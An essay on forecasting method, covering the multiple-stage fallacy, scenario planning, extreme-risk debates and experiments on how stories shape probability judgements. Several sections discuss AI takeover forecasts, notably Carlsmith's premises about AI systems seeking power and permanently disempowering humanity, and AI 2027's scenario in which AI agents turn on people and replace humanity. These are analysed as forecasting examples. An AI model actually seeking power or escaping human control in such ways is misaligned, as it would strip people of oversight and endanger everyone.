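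Yudkowsky thought that Silver had judged the later stages by how things looked in August. A candidate who has already won several states is stronger than he seemed the summer before, so a forecaster has to imagine learning of those wins before estimating the next stage. People rarely adjust far enough for a success they have only imagined. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can push any estimate towards zero by adding stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid the convention fight that Silver had made his sixth stage.

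A hidden common cause can make the error large. Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate is a much better campaigner than anyone realises. If he is, he has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and if he isn't, he has a 30% chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any one stage is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives less than 5%. But his chance of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%.

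Each success is evidence that he is a good campaigner, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60% at the first stage to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% at the later ones.

Trump's victory alone does not show that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things happen. The stronger evidence against Silver's method is that it still implied 25% in March, when people with money at stake put the chance at about 75%.

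Yudkowsky said that he never reasons by multiplying the probabilities of stages and advised others not to. Some readers objected that the word "fallacy" confuses multiplying probabilities with the mistakes people make while doing it. One recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, multiplied stages all the time. That is only an anecdote, but the multiplication rule is exact, and a forecaster who gives it up loses a way to catch stories that depend on too many things happening. Forecasters who multiply need a way to tell whether their conditional probabilities are too low.

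### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasters have argued at length about one such chain, which concerns artificial intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy most of the value its future could have had. He divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

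| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
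| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61%, and raising that mean to 68% would bring the overall probability to 10%. Few people can tell whether a premise about AI in 2070 is 61% or 68% likely, but a difference of that size across all six premises doubles the estimated risk.

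He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it. He called his total a lower bound because catastrophe could come even if a premise were false, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got a total of about 5%. But he warned that merging premises can hide how many separate claims an argument depends on. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because of his sense that specific visions of the future generally turn out wrong.

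Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thought the estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at every step, which pushes the combined probability of n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He got only 69% with the six-premise version, and took the gap as a sign that he had been shading his own figures.

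But that gap is only 8 points, while the two men were 72 points apart. Carlsmith's estimate also hardly changed when he halved the number of premises, although this is a weak check because he admitted he had grown used to thinking in terms of six. The length of the chain therefore seems to explain little of their disagreement. They differed over how soon powerful AI would arrive, how hard it would be to make safe, and whether governments would respond to early accidents. Soares expected the world to waste these warnings, while Carlsmith thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

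Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about which probabilities a forecaster should multiply. Carlsmith had restated his argument as a list of ways to survive, in which humanity is safe if any one premise fails, and this gave a 95% chance of survival. Soares answered that listing alternatives tends to make estimates too high, just as chaining conditions tends to make them too low, so the restatement didn't check the original estimate. He wanted survival to be estimated as a chain of conditions too. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

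Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a less competent field might still solve an easy problem. If survival is certain with all three and has a 50% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival is 61%. Soares's chain can therefore understate the chance of survival for the same reason that he thought Carlsmith's understated the risk. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland shared some of Soares's concern. He would have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he suspected that asking only how to avoid catastrophe biases estimates of the risk downwards.

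Some claims do require many unlikely things to happen, as Carlsmith pointed out, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. When one hidden factor, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, links several steps, he suggested making that factor a premise and also allowing for the case in which it is false. This method still multiplies the probabilities of the steps but removes most of the error.

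### When the estimates are explicitly conditional

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They assigned probabilities from 16% to 95% to ten events and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They conceded that the answer was low partly "by construction", because multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. But they denied making the usual mistakes of overlooking other routes to the outcome and using unconditional probabilities.

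The denial has some merit. Their estimates were explicitly conditional, and several differed from the ones they would have given otherwise. They assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, which raised their overall estimate. They also lowered it by assuming a higher risk of war and heavy regulation, because governments would see what was coming. Success at one step can make a later step harder, so correlation between steps doesn't always mean that multiplying their probabilities gives too low a result.

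It is valid to multiply any number of conditional probabilities. A critic who thinks the numbers are wrong has to say which ones and why. The 16% was the probability that running the AI would come to cost less than $25 an hour for the work of one person, assuming that someone had already invented the necessary algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than humans do. That looks low if the new algorithms would themselves speed up research on cheaper software and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose it because they judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected no more than a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. Evidence about computer chips or brains could therefore settle part of the dispute.

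### Many routes to the same outcome

People who think that chains understate risk often point out that a catastrophe, like the breakdown of the ten-part machine, can happen in many ways. If there are ten independent routes, and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Writing a scenario for each route is a way of finding out how many there are.

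The 18% depends on the routes being independent. The total would be 20% if no two routes could happen together, and 2% if all ten always did. Suppose the routes are ten ways a reactor could leak, all beginning with the same loss of cooling water. That loss has a 10% chance, and if it happens, each leak has an independent 20% chance. Each route is still 2% likely overall, but the chance of any leak is 0.10 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 9%. It can never exceed 10%, however many such routes the analyst adds, because there is no leak unless the cooling fails. An analyst working through ten separate stories might not notice that the best way to reduce this risk is to protect the cooling system.

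Double counting also inflates the total. A list of ten routes may contain only five separate ones if entries such as "operator error" and "valve left open" describe the same accident. Five routes at 2% each give a total of just under 10%.

The individual figures may also be too high, a problem raised in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People find moderate probabilities reasonable, so someone who thinks a route is very unlikely may write 2% when 0.2% would be more accurate. Across ten independent routes, that raises the total risk from about 2% to about 18%. Support theory predicts an error in the same direction, because people usually judge an event more likely when the ways it could happen are listed. Anyone who distrusts Carlsmith's chain because each figure might be too low should be equally suspicious of a long list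 of small risks.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, mostly month by month. In mid-2025 the company's AI agents make mistakes on simple tasks, and by the end of the year one called Agent-1 is helping with AI research. Its successors then speed up the development of even better agents. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times the speed of human thought. The story has two endings, one in which companies and governments keep racing and one in which they slow down. If they race, AI has replaced humanity by 2035 and keeps only records of human genomes and brain scans.

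A website presents the story alongside a dashboard of statistics that change as the reader scrolls. The story comes with several research appendices and the code for a set of simulations.

AI 2027 calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. Describing the whole scenario led Kokotajlo and his coauthors to notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes made a possibility seem more or less likely. Concrete predictions would also let people check years later who had been right, and the team has since begun grading its own. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Kevin Frazier that too few people were thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that only a very small group were using concrete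 stories to do so.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan (2026) that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but that a detailed one offers specific hypotheses. He was accepting the conjunction rule, and he thought the hypotheses were worth the loss of probability. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the year in the title was Kokotajlo's modal year for an explosion in machine intelligence, the single year he thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought the chance reached 50%, had moved to 2028 while he and his coauthors were writing. A modal year can still be improbable, so the title doesn't imply that they expected all this to happen in 2027. If a forecaster gives 15% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027,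 18% to 2028 and the rest to later years, 2027 is her mode and 2028 is her median, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

The other authors had later medians, running into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. The chance that events would also follow the plot, with its particular companies, spies and presidential decisions, was far lower. Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

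### What the critics of *AI 2027* said

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of claims about AI, argued in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 used storytelling where it should have used evidence. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified some of the techniques. Where the reader might ask how engineers built the next agent, the story moves to politics, and we learn about Agent-3 from a briefing to the president. The language starts neutral and becomes emotional. Marcus compared the effect to the Linda problem, and complained that the authors had not analysed other scenarios or said how likely they were.

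Marcus also tried to estimate the story's probability. If it needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the probability of all eight would be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% generous and assumed independence for simplicity, but the result comes almost entirely from these two assumptions, which makes his calculation a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy. A company that has built Agent-3 is much more likely than other companies to build Agent-4. If each step has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the probability of all eight is 0.4%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is 17%.

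His argument about delay is better. The agents in the story build one another, so if one arrives a year late, everything after it is a year late too. A story in which every step is on time is therefore close to the fastest possible. That fits Alexander's description of a fast scenario, but a reader who skipped his blog could easily miss it.

In an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo responded to the charge that the scenario was science fiction. He said that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he had tried to predict what would happen. Alexander then rewrote the story several times to make it more engaging, but its events remained the team's best guess. This answers the suggestion that they chose events for dramatic effect, but not Marcus's complaint about persuasion, because good prose makes even an honest guess more convincing without making it more likely to be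 right.

A computational physicist who worked through the published code in 2025 criticised the forecast beneath the story. It predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods started from measurements by METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The model began with tasks of 15 minutes and assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. In one version, which received about 40% of the forecasters' confidence, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take

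4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve fits any number of doublings into 45 months, after which it gives an infinite task length regardless of the starting length. Another reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. The forecast therefore barely depends on what AI can do today, even though that is the evidence it is supposed to be based on.

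The forecasters expected doublings to speed up because they thought a person who can already do week-long tasks needs relatively few new skills to do year-long ones. The physicist doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. He also objected that the model treated the 10% figure as certain, although it had a large effect on the answer.

Lifland read the criticism before it was published and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, and his revised model allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. He still disagreed about the method, and the physicist thought that most of his objections applied to the new version too. They could have this exchange because the forecasters had published their assumptions in enough detail for a stranger to test. That openness to testing is a large part of the case for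 writing forecasts this way.

Marcus pointed out that the appendix contained three forecasts for the superhuman coder, and only one gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. The scenario also requires machines that develop drives of their own and choose to turn on people, and humans who fail to stop them. The coding model does not estimate how likely those steps are, so even a perfect coding forecast would have covered only the early part of the scenario.

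## The case for keeping probabilities out of scenarios

Scott Alexander advised readers to treat *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many scenario planners would not have given it a percentile, because they judge a scenario by whether it could happen and whether working through it improves people's plans. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduced a special issue of the *California Management Review* on this approach. Planners typically write a small set of contrasting futures, and managers test their strategies against each one without trying to predict which will occur.

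These planners treat plausibility as a threshold. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a sufficiently plausible scenario as one with enough evidence to be considered "occurrable". Planners can treat two scenarios that meet this threshold alike, even if one is twenty times as likely as the other.

### Two uncertainties and four futures

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the eight stages of the standard method, Intuitive Logics. Suppose a health ministry uses it to ask how the country should protect itself against viruses built in laboratories over the next fifteen years. The team first lists forces that could matter, such as the price of DNA-making machines, the number of trained biologists and the speed of vaccine trials. It then draws arrows to show which forces affect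 which, and groups the linked ones. Each group leads to an outcome, such as how many people can build a virus or how long a vaccine takes.

For each outcome, the team writes down the two most extreme values it finds plausible. For example, a vaccine might take two months or two years. The team then ranks the outcomes by how uncertain they are and how much they matter, and uses the top two as the axes of a grid.

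| | A vaccine takes two years | A vaccine takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few hundred laboratories can build a virus | Locked Doors | Fire Brigade |
| Thousands of amateurs can build a virus | Open Season | Arms Race |

Finally, the team writes a story for each box explaining how the world got there, and the ministry tests its plans in all four. Laboratory inspections work well in Locked Doors but are nearly useless in Open Season, because inspectors can't find every garage. The ministry can find this weakness without anyone estimating how likely Open Season is.

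### Why planners leave the numbers out

One reason to leave probabilities out is that they draw attention to the most likely future. If the team gave Locked Doors a 60% chance, busy officials might plan for it and skim the other three stories, leaving a 40% chance that they had prepared for the wrong future.

Planners also object that probabilities must add up to 100%, which requires a complete list of possible futures, and their list is incomplete. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for this reason. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed rating outcomes by how surprised a person would be if they happened. Someone can rate several rival outcomes as equally unsurprising and add another without changing her other ratings. If she were using probabilities, she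 would have to lower the existing ones to make room for the new outcome.

Kaplan and Garrick responded to incomplete lists by adding a line for "other" scenarios. Derbyshire, Dhami and their coauthors reply that admitting there are unknown outcomes doesn't stop them from surprising us.

The third objection is that a probability can make a risk seem better understood than it is. A 1% chance of failure looks the same whether it comes from 10,000 test flights or a committee's guess, and officials may dismiss a possible disaster because of a low figure based on almost no evidence. But this is a weaker argument for leaving the figure out, since an analyst can state the quality of the evidence alongside it. Derbyshire and colleagues note that current frameworks for risk assessment require this.

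### Asking for surprises

Derbyshire and his coauthors think that plausibility has much the same weakness as probability. People judge whether a future is plausible by comparing it with what they already know, so a team looking for plausible extremes will stay close to the past. A surprise, by contrast, conflicts with what people know. The researchers therefore propose changing one word in the method, from "plausible" extremes to "surprising" ones.

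They tested this on 264 English-speaking graduates recruited online. Participants saw diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths and house prices, along with the figures for August 2021 (2,989 deaths in England and a median UK house price of £264,244). They then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months later. One group gave "surprising" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones. The table shows the average difference between the high and low values.

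| Wording | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,900 | 10,100 | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| Plausible | 4,000 | 10,700 | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Probable | 5,100 | 5,200 | £66,000 | £85,000 |

Asking for surprising values roughly doubled the range for house prices. The result for deaths is much less reliable. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. With the simple diagram it was ten times as wide, but the answers varied so much that a few enormous guesses probably account for most of the difference. "Plausible" and "probable" gave similar ranges for deaths, but "plausible" gave a somewhat wider range than "probable" for house prices overall.

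The researchers did not test whether the wider ranges were more accurate, and anyone can widen a range by naming an absurd number. The participants also worked alone for about twenty minutes, while a real exercise may bring experts together for several days. Still, the experiment suggests that a ministry's team would consider stranger futures if asked to. The team might, for instance, think of a virus that spreads through mosquitoes when every plan had assumed it would spread through people's breath.

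### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Once the ministry has its futures, it still has to choose a plan. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for this situation. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says the aim is to make better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts use a computer to test each plan under discussion against a very large number of futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plans and look for one that does tolerably well across all the futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

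The ministry can do a small version by hand. Here are invented scores out of 100 for three plans that cost the same. A score of 50 or more is tolerable.

| Plan | Locked Doors | Fire Brigade | Open Season | Arms Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect laboratories | 90 | 95 | 10 | 40 |
| Build vaccine factories | 40 | 90 | 20 | 85 |
| Clean the air in public buildings | 60 | 65 | 55 | 60 |

Cleaning the air is the robust choice because it is the only plan that is tolerable in every scenario, although it is the best plan only in Open Season. But this result depends on which scenarios the team included. If the team had thought it implausible that amateurs could build viruses, it would have dropped Open Season and Arms Race, and inspections would have been clearly the best plan, with scores of 90 and 95 in the remaining scenarios.

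Suppose the team adds a fifth future, in which mosquitoes carry the virus. Inspections score 45 there, vaccine factories 60 and clean air 5. No plan is now tolerable in every future, so the ministry needs a more precise rule. *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* lists several that analysts use. They can count the futures in which a plan is tolerable, compare the plans' worst scores, or compare their largest regrets. A plan's regret in a given future is the best score any plan achieves there minus its own score.

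| Rule | Choice with four futures | Choice with five futures |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable in the most futures | Clean air (4 of 4) | Clean air (4 of 5) |
| Highest worst score | Clean air (55) | Vaccine factories (20) |
| Smallest maximum regret | Clean air (30) | Inspections (45) |

All three rules led to the same plan until the team included the mosquito scenario, and then each led to a different one. Water engineers have met a similar problem in practice. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, found important differences between the designs that were most robust under different groups of climate scenarios.

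Before reorganising its programme around mosquitoes, the ministry would want to know how likely they are to carry such a virus. If the other four futures are equally likely, clean air has the highest average score when the mosquito future has less than about a 2% chance, and vaccine factories score higher above that. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss the challenge that robust choices may seem sensible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities.

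The grid also contains hidden assumptions about likelihood. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that analyses without probabilities still make assumptions about the range of each uncertain factor and whether the factors are independent. In the ministry's case, cheap DNA machines might also speed up vaccine research, which would make Open Season much less likely than its quarter of the grid suggests.

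### When readers supply the odds

Readers assign probabilities to a scenario even when it gives none. Derbyshire's participants gave similar answers for "plausible" and "probable", which suggests that many people barely distinguish the two. An official who mistakes a detailed story's plausibility for its probability can make the same error as the forecasters in Istanbul, and the scenario has no figure that could correct her.

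Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote three futures for human spaceflight after a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, so they appear to have judged the odds for themselves. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own. Yet the idea of linking partners survived, and the centre later formed alliances with industry. Scenario planners can fairly claim this as a success, since the story was useful to people who had refused to believe it. But one case can't show that the centre formed the alliances because of the scenario.

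Some planners tell managers to treat every scenario as equally likely. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) contrasts this argument with the case for stating judgements openly as probabilities. Treating scenarios as equally likely already assigns them probabilities. With four scenarios, the ministry would be giving a 50% chance to the two in which amateurs can build viruses. If a writer split one of those two, Open Season, into two stories, that chance would rise to 60% without any new evidence.

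Without probabilities or agreed standards of quality, an organisation can also choose scenarios that suit it. A study in the same special issue found that most of the 24 large Australian companies it examined gave little detail about how they built their climate scenarios or used them in decisions. The differences between companies left room for them to pick favourable futures.

A ministry that can afford to prepare for only one of ten plausible disasters needs a reason to choose that one. Severity is part of the reason, but a government that ignored likelihood would spend as much on a one-in-a-million disaster as on an equally severe one with a one-in-ten chance. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) defend combining scenarios with probability forecasts in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, though several commentators doubted that this could work under deep uncertainty.

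### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, objects to many probability forecasts on mathematical grounds. He once worked on this objection with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters" with unusually good records. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguished yes-or-no questions from real exposures, where the size of the loss also matters. The two later fell out over what the distinction meant for forecasting.

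Wars and pandemics are fat-tailed, meaning that the few largest ones are so much bigger than the rest that they dominate the total harm. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that single forecasts of such events are useless for managing risk, and called the use of tournaments for this purpose a "masquerade". Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, gave the main formula. Let P(K) be the probability that deaths exceed a threshold K. The expected deaths from events above the threshold are

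G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The expected annual deaths from events above a threshold are the sum of two terms. The first is the annual probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the number of deaths at the threshold. The second is the expected deaths beyond the threshold, and it can be far larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. The first term is 10,000 deaths a year. If the probability of more than x deaths falls in proportion to 1/x³ above a million, the total is 15,000 deaths a year. If it falls in proportion to 1/x^1.1, the total is 110,000. A forecaster who says 1% gets the same Brier score in both cases, although the expected harm is about seven times larger in the second.

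The power of x is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. Taleb and his coauthors put it below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the integral for the expected number of deaths infinite. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true expectation is finite, but it depends heavily on the largest disasters, where evidence is scarcest. For dangers that multiply and threaten everyone, Taleb and his coauthors recommend acting early, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane before takeoff.

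Scenario planners can use this argument against a single figure such as 1%, but it doesn't support giving up probabilities. The shape of a distribution's tail describes how probable extreme events are, and Taleb and his coauthors want analysts to estimate it with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest events. That method requires a record of past events, such as wars or pandemics, and a new technology has no such record.

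In their 2022 reply, *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers said that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The tournaments used questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Better answers to these questions could still help, for example by revealing early signs of a larger disaster. In the reply's illustrative figures, superforecasters who catch half of real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If both groups are cautious enough to catch 99% of threats, the false-alarm rates are 90% and 96%. Skill therefore helps least when forecasters are very cautious, as Taleb advises.

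Tetlock and colleagues also argued that precaution depends on unstated judgments of probability. Governments can't prepare fully for every threat, and without some way to dismiss improbable ones, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology. They gave genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as examples. Taleb and his coauthors had proposed limiting precaution to systemic dangers that multiply, which excludes many stories but doesn't rank the rest.

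In their 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues denied that the two approaches were complementary. They asked for proof that raising the estimated probability of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock's side had chosen a more favourable example, in which a president's estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10%. It is much easier to see how the change in the pandemic estimate could affect a budget.

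Taleb's formula also leaves a role for probability forecasts. The integral adds up the probabilities of exceeding ever higher thresholds, so a forecaster could estimate the chances of more than a million, ten million and a hundred million deaths to approximate the tail. Those estimates are hard to get right. Tetlock and his coauthors conceded that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to such rare events, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect training to help less as events become rarer. Expertise may help with some slower dangers. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that experts outperformed non-experts on the spread of nuclear weapons over every forecast period, but had no such consistent advantage on changes to national borders.

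## How stories change judgements of likelihood in experiments

Readers tend to estimate probabilities for a scenario even when it contains none. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether imagining an event, or reading a story about it, makes people think it more likely. In these experiments everyone judges the same event, but only some people have imagined it or read about it, whereas the two groups of forecasters in Istanbul judged different events.

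A story usually raises people's estimates of likelihood, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what they are asked. When people answer in percentages, the effect tends to be small. In the experiment that isolated it most cleanly, estimates moved by about four percentage points. When people instead rate how risky something is, a few stories can affect their ratings more than a statistic does.

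### Imagining an election

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two early experiments. In one, conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. The instructions contained no news about the voters, so neither group had learned anything that could justify the difference.

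In his other experiment, he asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion the year before. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get a bid to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season. But imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record. This may be because a bid is a single event that is easy to picture, while a record is a total.

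Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine winning a contest or getting arrested for a crime. In both cases, people came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. Participants in an experiment may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, but few would buy a subscription for that reason. However, the homeowners may have subscribed because imagining the service made them want it, rather than because it changed their judgement of probability.

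Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had some students read about a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it was less likely. A scenario about an obscure technical failure could therefore reassure readers who can't picture it, even if the failure is dangerous.

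### Ease, causes and absorption

One explanation psychologists give for these results is that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples or images of it come to mind, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A student who has just pictured Carter's victory speech can easily picture it again, and may take that ease as a sign that Carter will win.

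If people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, they should stop doing so when they think something irrelevant caused that ease. *The availability heuristic revisited* tested this idea with 28 students. Their frequency estimates were lowest when they believed that an irrelevant feature of the setting was helping them recall examples, and highest when they believed that it was hindering them. If examples come to mind despite an obstacle, it is natural to conclude that there are many. The sample was very small, but the method separates the feeling of ease from the examples themselves.

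The difficulty of recalling examples can even outweigh the examples themselves. In one experiment, people asked to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall twelve when they had been unassertive. Finding twelve examples is hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as evidence about themselves. A forecaster who tries to list twelve routes to nuclear war might make the same mistake. If she can think of only seven, she may conclude that nuclear war is unlikely, even though she has just identified seven ways it could start.

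Another explanation is that people who imagine an event also think of causes for it. A student who imagines a Carter victory may recall that voters were angry about Watergate, and this reason will still seem convincing after the exercise. Carroll tested this by asking some students to explain the imagined result as well. Their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it, which favours ease of recall as the explanation. But students who imagine a victory may explain it to themselves unprompted, and with fewer than a hundred students in each experiment, Carroll could have missed a moderate effect. Causes clearly matter in other tasks, such as the question about Mr. F.'s heart attack.

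Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied transportation, or absorption in a story, which may make readers less inclined to argue with it. They had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and noticed fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fiction made little difference. It is hard to tell cause from effect, though, because a person who already thinks malls are dangerous may find such a story more absorbing.

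An experiment about a dam could separate these explanations. One group would picture a flooded valley, another would explain what might crack the wall, and a third would read a gripping story about the night of the flood. All three groups would then estimate the chance that the dam will fail.

- If ease of recall is responsible, the first group should lower its estimates when the researchers point out that a photograph on the page made the flood easy to picture.
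- If causes are responsible, that remark should have little effect on the second group, but evidence that the wall can't crack in the way they described should lower their estimates.
- If transportation is responsible, interrupting the third group with a ringing telephone should weaken the story's effect.

A forecaster who wants to correct an estimate can ask an engineer to check the causes a scenario describes, if those causes are what changed the estimate. She may have nothing to check if the estimate changed because the scenario was easy to imagine or because the story was absorbing.

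### Stories against frequencies

A forecaster often has a base rate as well as a story. Hendrickx, Vlek and Oppewal (1989) and Hendrickx, Vlek and Caljé (1992) compared the effects of accident frequencies with those of descriptions of how accidents happen. The weight people gave to each depended on the scale of the risk and how much a person could control it. Results from experiments on everyday risks may therefore not hold for a reactor accident or a nuclear war.

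Stories don't always affect judgements of likelihood more than frequencies do. Mevissen and colleagues (2009) gave people information about two sexually transmitted infections, chlamydia and HIV. Reading frequencies made participants feel more susceptible to chlamydia. Reading a scenario seemed to do so only among people not in an intimate relationship, and neither changed how susceptible people felt to HIV. The scenario may have had more effect on single people because they could more easily see themselves in it, but the researchers also considered defensive reactions and the severity of the disease as explanations.

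Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, showed how much the result depends on the question. They told 277 students at the University of Erfurt that either 5% or 40% of people given a vaccine against an invented disease had a bad reaction, and illustrated the figure with a grid of 100 coloured symbols. The students then read twenty posts from an imaginary internet forum, in which either one person or eight people described a bad reaction. The posts therefore also implied a rate of 5% or 40%, which sometimes matched the official figure and sometimes contradicted it.

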